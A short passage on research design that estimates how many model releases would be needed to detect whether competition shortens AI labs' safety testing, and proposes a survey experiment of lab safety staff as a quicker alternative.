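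Even with full access, researchers would need years to answer the question. Suppose testing periods typically vary by 30 days around their average, and extra competition shortens them by 10 days. Researchers would need about 280 releases, half of them under each level of competition, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect at the usual standard of evidence. Nine labs that each made six major releases a year would take more than five years to reach that number, and longer if releases from the same lab resemble one another.

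A survey like Hill and Stein's would be much quicker. Researchers could describe the same unfinished model to safety staff at several labs, randomly vary whether the model has one close competitor or five, and ask which tests they would expect to complete before launch. This would vary the number of competitors directly, though it would measure what staff expect rather than what their companies do.
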